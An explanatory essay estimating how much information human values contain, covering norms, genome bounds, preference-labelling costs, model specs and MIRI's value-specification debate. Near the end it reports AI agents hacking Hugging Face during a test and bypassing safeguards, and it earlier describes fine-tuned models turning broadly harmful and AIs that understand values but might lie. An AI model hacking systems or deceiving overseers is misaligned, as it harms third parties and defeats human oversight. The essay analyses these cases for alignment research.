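Psychologists often describe people's values with far less information. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values has ten categories, including security, tradition and achievement. In one version of his questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of 40 people and choose one of six answers for how similar they are to each. A full set of answers contains at most 40 × log₂ 6, or about 103 bits. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* suggests that one kilobyte could hold many personality, ability and other scores, which together would predict a lot about a person.

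These scores are useful for comparing people, but they leave out almost everything those people have learned. Two women may give tradition the same high score even though one fasts during Ramadan and the other gives up chocolate for Lent. The scores omit the details of both traditions, including what to do when a fast falls on the day of a friend's wedding. The 103 bits are a conditional description length for a receiver who already knows a great deal about human societies.

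The same confusion can arise with language models. *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* argues that human values may have only a few underlying dimensions. A commenter supports this with experiments in which models trained to write bad code also gave harmful medical advice and praised Hitler. One or a few directions in a model's internal activity often controlled the change, as if the model had a general scale from good to evil.

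Another commenter replies that a model probably also has very few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The number is meaningful only because the rest of the model contains information about elephants. Similarly, recording a position on a scale of goodness takes only a few bits, but the knowledge needed to place actions on that scale could take many more.

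### Why norms might fit in a few megabytes

People have to be able to teach norms to children, which limits how complicated the norms can be. The workers who wrote rules for Forbes and colleagues expressed each one in about ten words. A single rule can also cover many cases. A child who learns not to take other people's things doesn't need a separate rule for every toy.

Norms are also stable and widely shared. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* describes an international survey of everyday norms and reports extraordinary agreement about which behaviour is appropriate where, with little change in 20 years. If people needed enormous amounts of evidence to learn each norm, we might expect neighbours and generations to disagree more.

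Some of this knowledge is evidently available in text. According to Eriksson and colleagues, an earlier study found that language models estimated everyday American norms more accurately than most human participants did. A learner can therefore pick up many norms without taking part in social situations. But the models were trained on far more text than any person reads, so we can't infer from their success how few bits would be enough.

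A total between 100 kilobytes and a few megabytes therefore seems reasonable for norms that people could state as general rules. It is harder to estimate how much of their values people could state this way.

### What a list of rules leaves out

Rules often conflict. Forbes and colleagues give the example of punching a friend who stole from you. Relevant rules include that you shouldn't injure people, people shouldn't steal, it's bad to betray a friend, and it's okay to want revenge. Someone who knows all four still has to decide how much each one matters in this case.

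Learning which rule takes priority in a conflict would add little if people ranked their rules in a fixed order. Putting 13,000 rules in order takes log₂(13,000!), or about 159,000 bits (20 kilobytes). But if people had to learn the priority separately for each of the 84 million pairs, at 1 bit per pair, this would take more than 10 megabytes, over 100 times as much as the rules themselves. The true amount should be well below this, because most pairs never conflict and people can presumably generalise from one conflict to another. On the other hand, the right answer may depend on details such as what the friend stole and whether he was hungry.

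*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026) tries to test this kind of judgment with dilemmas from a popular Danish podcast, whose guests discuss each one and suggest what to do. The paper uses these dilemmas because they are socially difficult, whereas a Dane would know the answers to many ordinary questions about Danish culture. Guests may avoid controversial opinions in public, and the producers may prefer entertaining dilemmas to typical ones, so the answers are an imperfect record of Danish norms. Still, guests wouldn't need to debate the dilemmas if a simple list of rules settled them.

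Attachments to particular people and places could add as much information as the rules do. Suppose someone cares deeply about 100 people and places, and what she remembers about each would fill 20,000 words. At 5 bits a word, that is 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Her loyalty to an old friend may depend on what he did when her father was dying. Recording only how much she loves each person or place, as a score out of ten, would take a few hundred bits, but it would leave out that memory and what she thinks she owes him.

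Values are also hard to separate from knowledge of the world. The rule that it's bad to expose others to second-hand smoke can take as few as 50 bits, but only for someone who already knows what smoke is and that it damages lungs. If we include the background knowledge for every rule, we count much of what the person knows about bodies, money, families and everything else people have rules about.

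*Complexity of value*, a page on LessWrong's wiki, argues that no small set of simple rules can summarise what people care about, and that leaving out even one value could be disastrous. For example, a future with everything people value except novelty might consist of everyone repeating the same ideal experience forever. This is an argument against very short lists, but it doesn't imply that values take gigabytes, since even the 13,000 rules in the low estimate are far more than a few simple principles.

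### One person, one culture and everyone alive

The full set of rules in *Social Chemistry 101* doesn't describe any one person, because the 137 people who contributed to it didn't agree about everything. A culture's shared norms should take fewer bits to describe than any one member's norms, since each member knows the shared norms and also has rules from her own family, job and friends.

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses a part of the collection suited to studying such disagreements, in which 50 people rated each of 400 rules. Forbes and colleagues analysed those ratings and found that only one of eight characteristics, the political leaning of a worker's state, predicted how much social pressure the worker felt, and its effect was small. Age, income and education made no detectable difference. This suggests that the workers shared many norms, though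 they were also a fairly uniform group.

Cultures also have much in common. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports an international survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies judged 15 behaviours in 10 situations. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) describes the similarities as "much greater than the differences".

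Recording all 150 norms separately for every society would take 27,000 bits, at 2 bits per norm. Recording one worldwide average for each norm, and then how each society differs from it, would take fewer. A summary of the survey by Eriksson and his co-authors attributes the differences to a single dimension, the priority that a society gives to individualising moral concerns over binding ones. If that dimension explained every difference exactly, one number per society would be enough to describe them. At 5 bits per society, the total would be 750 bits, including the worldwide averages.

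The real differences must take more than this. Eriksson and colleagues note that the pattern can change from one behaviour to another, so a society that is strict about kissing in public may be relaxed about people reading newspapers in company. They asked four language models to predict the survey's results, and the models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. For a typical norm, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. The models may have learned more about these differences than their answers showed, or people may not have written much of this knowledge down.

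The total amount of information in the values of everyone alive depends on whether we count shared values once or separately for each person. If 8 billion people each had 1.25 to 12.5 megabytes of values, counting them separately would give 10 to 100 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). People share most of their norms, however. If we recorded those once and added a kilobyte of personal differences for each person, the total would be about 8 terabytes.

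Personal attachments don't compress in this way, because most people love different friends and different houses. At 1.25 megabytes per person, the attachments of 8 billion people come to 10 petabytes, though relatives and friends share some memories. If attachments count as values, they make up nearly all of humanity's total, though they may be only a modest part of one person's.

Societies also keep norms in law books, religious commentaries and professional codes that no single person has learned. A judge can look up an old ruling that everyone alive has forgotten. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* describes a hypothetical 10,000 large books, whose text would take someone nearly 80 years to absorb at 10 bits a second, without sleeping. Institutions let people use such knowledge without memorizing it, so adding up individual memories would miss it.

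Even a complete record wouldn't show which values should win when people disagree. Nayebi proves in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* that with enough people or separate objectives, no amount of computing power can remove the need for communication to reach agreement. The amount of communication needed could be large even if each person's values fit in a few megabytes.

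## What these figures imply for specifying human values

The effort needed to get an AI system to act on human values depends partly on how long a description of those values has to be. Estimates of how much people learn suggest an upper limit on that length.

### The bounding argument

An adult's values come from her genes, her experience and chance events in the development of her brain. Her genome contains at most about 6 billion bits, and experience can't add more than she has learned. So if chance adds little, a description of her values doesn't have to be longer than her genome plus what she has learned.

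A person's genome and everything she remembers add up to 0.9 gigabytes, using Landauer's estimate of a billion bits for memory. The total is 4.5 gigabytes if we instead use Zheng and Meister's limit on what someone could take in over a century. Either total is enough to describe the whole person, including her liver and her knowledge of chess. Describing her values can't take more information than that, because anyone who could reconstruct her from the full description could ask her what she values.

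*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* makes a similar argument but starts from a limit of about 10 gigabytes, because it includes the genomes of enough crop species to feed a simulated society. Wheat alone has more than four times as much DNA as a person. The essay applies this limit only to values that don't depend on history or social context. Adding the information a person has learned should raise the limit enough to cover the other values too.

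### The genome figure

Dynomight's *How Much Information is in DNA?* starts with a raw count of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, for human DNA. A person has two versions of most of this DNA, one from each parent, but they are so similar that listing the differences adds little to the count.

The genome probably contributes less information than its raw length suggests. By Smith's figures, a lungfish has 30 times as much DNA as a human. Smith argues that about 98 percent of human DNA has no function, which leaves around 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes.

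Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to work on AI alignment, also reached 25 megabytes, but by a different method. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, he considered how much information natural selection can maintain. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection has picked one child in eight, which supplies at most 3 bits per generation. Meanwhile, mutations damage genes at random, so a genome with too much meaningful content would decay faster than selection could repair it. Yudkowsky later added that his assumptions might be unrealistic. Wei Dai rewrote his simulation and got a result that, if it held generally, would allow the entire genome to be meaningful.

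Smith also tried to isolate the information that makes people intelligent. He estimated that the network of chemical reactions in a human cell takes 2.4 or 32 million bits to describe, depending on the model, and that 2 percent of this, or 6 or 81 kilobytes, distinguishes humans from unintelligent animals. This is the length of a description for someone who already knows how to build an animal, so we can't use it as the genome's share of the sum.

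If only 12.5 megabytes of the genome matter, the lower total falls from 0.9 gigabytes to about 0.14 gigabytes. That is still as much information as 220 million words of English.

### What chance adds

Chance is harder to dismiss, because identical twins who grow up in the same home become different people despite having nearly the same genes and similar experiences. The strengths of a brain's synapses could hold about 62.5 terabytes, and genes and learning seem to account for only a tiny part of that. If the rest is random, describing one brain exactly would take about 14,000 times as much data as the 4.5-gigabyte sum.

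Most of this randomness presumably doesn't affect what a person values, just as the exact positions of air molecules don't affect the temperature of a room. A receiver could fill in the details with random numbers and get someone with human values, though perhaps not the values of the woman we started with. Describing hers would require adding the chance events that shaped them, and nobody knows how many bits those take. The bound is therefore more likely to hold for typical human values than for one person's.

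### A receiver that can run human development

The argument relies on the unstated premise that the receiver of a genome can work out what it builds. A genome is a short description of a human being only for such a receiver.

A commenter on *mechanisms too simple for humans to design* objects that DNA is more like a seed from which an algorithm generates an organism, and that the algorithm contains more complexity than the DNA. A reply compares this with the video game Minecraft, which generates whole worlds from short seeds. But to find a seed that produces a particular arrangement of blocks that takes 100 bits to specify, you have to search through about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds.

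Some of what turns DNA into a person is ordinary chemistry, which would work the same way if humans had never evolved, though the reply is right that useful design has to come from somewhere. A receiver who knows chemistry needs only the genome and the contents of a fertilised egg, but one who doesn't know how proteins fold couldn't make sense of the genome's 3 billion letters.

A receiver who knows all the chemistry still has to do the calculation. An adult's body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and molecular simulations typically advance 10⁻¹⁵ seconds at a time. Simulating every atom for 20 years would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ atom updates. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ updates a second would need about 10²⁶ years. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* predicts that an advanced AI would find shortcuts that reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude, but says the amount remaining could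 still be ludicrous.

The receiver would also have to supply an upbringing. Landauer's billion bits describe the difference that experience made to people who already had working brains, not the experience itself. To reproduce that difference, the receiver must either give a simulated child the experiences, which arrive at up to a billion bits a second, or know which synapses to change. The receiver would also have to supply the child's parents and neighbours.

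A commenter on *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* points out that with unlimited computing power, a few bits would be enough to specify human values, because simple physical laws ultimately produced both people and everything they learn from. By that standard, a description of those laws nearly specifies human values, but an AI system can't act on it.

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* therefore estimates how long the description would have to be for a receiver only slightly more intelligent than a person, which gives a range of 100 megabytes to a terabyte. Most of this range lies above the length of the genome, because the description has to state the results of human development instead of leaving the receiver to compute them.

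### What a limit on length leaves open

The bounding argument implies that a description of a certain length exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it. Mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every object. Finding a description that merely works can also be hard. As MIRI noted in its 2017 technical agenda, nobody could plausibly write down a rule that identifies cats in pictures, but a program can learn one from examples. The rule was always short enough to fit on a computer, but people couldn't find it until they had the right learning methods and enough examples.

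A complete description of someone's present values may also fail to settle what they imply in new situations. Suppose we asked a perfect simulation of a thoughtful woman whether deleting one of two identical copies of a digital mind is murder, a question she has never considered. Her answer might depend on which argument she heard first, or on whether she had slept well. We could get an answer for every way of asking, but we couldn't determine from the simulation which answer counts.

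Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was roughly to use what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it longer. It can be stated in one sentence, but it leaves open how much longer they should think, who should inform them, and what to do if they end up disagreeing.

### The small-target argument

Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are complex and that leaving out even one part can ruin the outcome. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) discusses an essay in which he illustrates this with a wish. A child whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from the building's centre, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The child also wanted her alive and unhurt, but didn't include that in the wish. Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, used a scene from *Fantasia* to make a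 similar point. Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because the instruction left out everything else he cared about.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a message of finite length could describe every judgment a person would make, but that "just because this complexity is finite does not make it small". The bounding argument gives a numerical bound on the length of that message, so it doesn't contradict him.

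If most specifications lead to disaster, good ones are a small target. Nobody could hit that target by luck, whether a specification takes 1 megabyte, which allows 2^8,000,000 possible strings, or 1 gigabyte, which allows 2^8,000,000,000. In a discussion of how life began, Smith calculated that Earth could have tried about 2^250 arrangements if every atom had taken part in a new one every nanosecond for a billion years. Blind search on that scale could find a particular string of 250 bits, which is about 50 words of English.

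Even if only one bit in a hundred matters, a megabyte still contains 80,000 bits that have to be right. Learning that human values take a megabyte rather than a gigabyte is therefore no reason to be more optimistic about matching them by chance.

Yudkowsky has compared values to a phone number, because dialling nine digits out of ten correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent like your friend. Finding a ten-digit number could take 10 billion attempts if you guess all the digits at once, but it takes at most 100 if somebody tells you after each digit whether it was right. An AI system also gets information along the way during training, and how much it needs depends partly on the length of the specification.

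*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* doubts that values are as fragile as phone numbers, where one wrong digit makes the whole number useless. In parenting and medicine, a few mistakes are fatal, but most of what there is to learn concerns rarer or less serious problems. A doctor who has memorised 99.99 percent of a textbook is dangerous if the missing part leads him to prescribe strychnine for colds, but most other gaps of that size would do little harm. Similarly, getting 13 rules wrong in a list of 13,000 would matter far more if those rules concerned killing than if they concerned table manners.

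The essay also imagines that humans find the remains of an extinct alien civilisation and try to raise a new generation from its DNA. They have the aliens' books on parenting and medicine, and a language model trained on the aliens' writing. The humans would make mistakes, and might even poison the first children, but the essay estimates a better than even chance that they would soon do a better job than abusive alien parents, because the children could complain.

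This makes a good case that people can care for beings they understand imperfectly, as long as they can correct their mistakes. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky, who worried about an AI too powerful for anyone to correct. The essay partly agrees with him, since it says people would lose any contest with a superhuman AI and should arrange never to be in one.

### The cost of a megabyte

Companies train language models partly by showing people two answers and asking which is better. Each judgment carries at most 1 bit, so conveying a megabyte this way takes at least 8 million judgments, unless the model already contains most of that information.

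At ten seconds each, 8 million judgments take about 22,000 hours, which a thousand people could finish in three working days. A gigabyte would take them 11 years of full-time work. The difference in length therefore matters a good deal here, although it didn't matter for the chance of succeeding by blind luck.

These are minimum figures. If the judges give the wrong answer a tenth of the time, each judgment carries only 0.53 bits, and a megabyte takes 15 million judgments. Questions whose answers the model can already predict with 99 percent confidence yield even less, an average of 0.08 bits each, so a megabyte would take 100 million of them. The best questions are ones that people can answer reliably but the model can't yet predict. A ten-word rule carries much more than a single judgment, about 50 bits, so 160,000 such rules would contain a megabyte.

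What a model has already learned affects the number of judgments needed more than any of these other factors. If it has learned 99 percent of a one-megabyte description of human values, the rest takes 80,000 judgments at one bit each.

*Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* gives a much more pessimistic calculation. It concerns a learner that watches an expert act and tries to work out what the expert is aiming for. The learner knows in advance which *k* features of a situation might matter but not how much weight the expert gives to each. The post uses a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for the number of demonstrations, *m*:

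*m* ≥ (2*k* / (ε(1 − γ))²) ln(2*k*/δ)

Here ε is the largest error we will accept, δ is the chance of a larger one, and γ determines how far ahead the expert plans. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. With γ at 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps, 1,000 features require 21 billion demonstrations and 10 features require 120 million. The post concludes that people could never teach an AI complex values this way, and that alignment may be possible only because human values have few dimensions.

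But the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and the learner might need far fewer. The example also involves little information. Recording the weights of 1,000 known features at 10 bits each takes 10,000 bits, or a little over a kilobyte. So a figure in the billions would reflect this method of learning more than how much information human values contain.

The post suggests testing whether people's values vary along about ten dimensions. If they do, a program that predicts someone's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons, which contain at most one bit each, and then level off. Even then, the result would measure only how many bits a program needs to distinguish one person from another when it already has a model of people in general.

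### How a short text can refer to a large body of knowledge

AI companies also describe in writing how they want their models to behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which covers the models behind ChatGPT, is about 240,000 characters long. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is a little under 200,000. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts it at over 35,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. At 1 bit per character, the *Model Spec* contains about 30 kilobytes of information and the constitution about 25. Together they are shorter than a 100,000-word novel.

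A megabyte could hold more than 30 copies of either document. They can be this short because the receiver has already read an enormous amount of human writing. For example, the *Model Spec* forbids helping with "crimes against humanity". Those three words take about 15 bits, but a reader who had never heard of law, war or cruelty would need a legal explanation that could fill a bookshelf.

The *Model Spec* ranks five levels of authority, so that a rule from OpenAI overrides a request from a user. Choosing one order for five things takes log₂(5!) bits, or just under 7. But to apply the ranking, a model has to know what a user is, what counts as a conflict between two instructions, and when a request implies something it doesn't state. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

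Anthropic openly relies on this background knowledge. It describes Claude with words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude to reason with concepts from human text. It generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out any rule Anthropic might have written.

*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* suggests taking this further and supplying much of the content as a bibliography. Suppose a library has 100 million books. Identifying one takes 26.6 bits, so a list of 10,000 takes about 33 kilobytes, while the text of those books would take about 3 gigabytes. A commenter on the essay argues that the relevant measure is how much more information is needed to specify human values to someone who already has a snapshot of the internet, and expects it to be much lower than the essay's range, but gives no figure.

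The 25 or 30 kilobytes aren't that figure either, because both documents describe how an assistant should behave and don't attempt to describe everything people value. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. OpenAI also says that the public version of the spec may omit some details. But some of the text is deliberately redundant, because spelling out default behaviours that a model could in theory derive from general principles makes the model more predictable.

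A short text also works only if the writer and the reader mean the same thing by its words. People disagree measurably about the meaning of "penguin", and they surely disagree more about "harm". A model can infer more from an instruction than its writers intended. For example, Anthropic worries that if it trained Claude to recommend professional help whenever people discuss their feelings, even when that didn't help them, Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

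Worked examples can show what the words mean, but only if the answers aren't obvious. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, to help models use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found its philosophy similar to the old version's, but complained that many of the new examples had overdetermined answers and didn't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If a model would already have given the right answer with 99 percent confidence, the example supplies about 0.01 bits of information.

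### Whether language models have weakened the complexity argument

In a 2023 essay, Barnett asked whether people at MIRI should now think alignment is easier than they once did, given that language models can answer moral questions sensibly. He acknowledged that MIRI had never expected AI to be unable to understand human values. His claim concerned what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to produce something people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that merely understands values doesn't solve this, because it might lie or say nothing.

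Barnett argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was close to solving the problem about as well as an average person would. It usually did what people meant, even when they expressed it badly, and anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good. He thought this showed that the complexity of values was a smaller obstacle than MIRI had claimed. Human values are too complex for anyone to write out by hand, so an AI has to learn them, but language models do learn them.

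Barnett reports that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger have replied that the argument was always about getting an AI to care about human values, and that GPT-4's understanding of them is no evidence that it cares. MIRI's 2017 agenda had made this point by comparing AI to people, who can understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without therefore objecting to contraceptives. Soares has also written that most of the alignment problem is getting a powerful AI to aim at anything people choose, and that choosing the aim is a smaller part.

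Barnett agrees that GPT-4 may not care about human values. But he quotes several passages in which MIRI researchers treated specifying the right goal as a serious problem in itself. In a 2017 talk, Soares asked how people could make sure they gave an AI the correct objectives. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. Barnett suspects that they expected this ability to arrive only just before AI became dangerously powerful, too late to help specify values.

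Barnett seems to be right about the difficulty of describing values. Before language models, the only way to tell a computer that an outcome should be "good" was to define the word, but now a sentence is often enough. In 2017, Arbital, a website with many articles on alignment, suggested that a rule for learning human values from evidence could be much shorter than the values themselves. It also said that critics had immediately found fatal problems in every formal proposal for such a rule up to then. A language model lets people refer to values without writing them out, though it isn't a formal rule of that kind.

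A model's judgments may not be good enough for a powerful AI to maximise. Suppose one in every million outcomes is terrible but gets the model's highest rating. Someone who asks the model about a thousand outcomes will probably never see one of these mistakes, but a system that searches a billion outcomes for the best one will come across about a thousand of them and may well pick one. Barnett thinks human-level judgment is a fair standard because Yudkowsky's essay about wishes concerned judgments that ordinary people make. That is a reasonable answer to the historical question, but an ordinary person's judgment might also fail under a search like this.

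A 2026 case illustrates the difference between knowing values and acting on them. During a test, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes this as an example of how advanced models can break rules or bypass safeguards while pursuing the goals people give them.

A longer description of human values probably wouldn't have prevented the attack. Current language models can easily explain why it is wrong to break into another company's computers, and OpenAI had already published tens of thousands of words about how its models should behave. Clearer instructions might have helped if the agents misunderstood what the test allowed. According to CNA, OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the updated *Model Spec* and that it is looking for training methods that would help them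 internalise its principles. Anthropic similarly warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution.

Nobody has measured how many bits it takes to make a model act on values it already knows, but it may not take many. In the experiments that trained models to write bad code, one or a few internal directions often controlled the wider bad behaviour that followed. One commenter on *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* hopes that training a model to behave well in many respects would likewise make it behave well in others. If so, people could make a model act on good values with a short description and a small change, but an equally small change could undo this.
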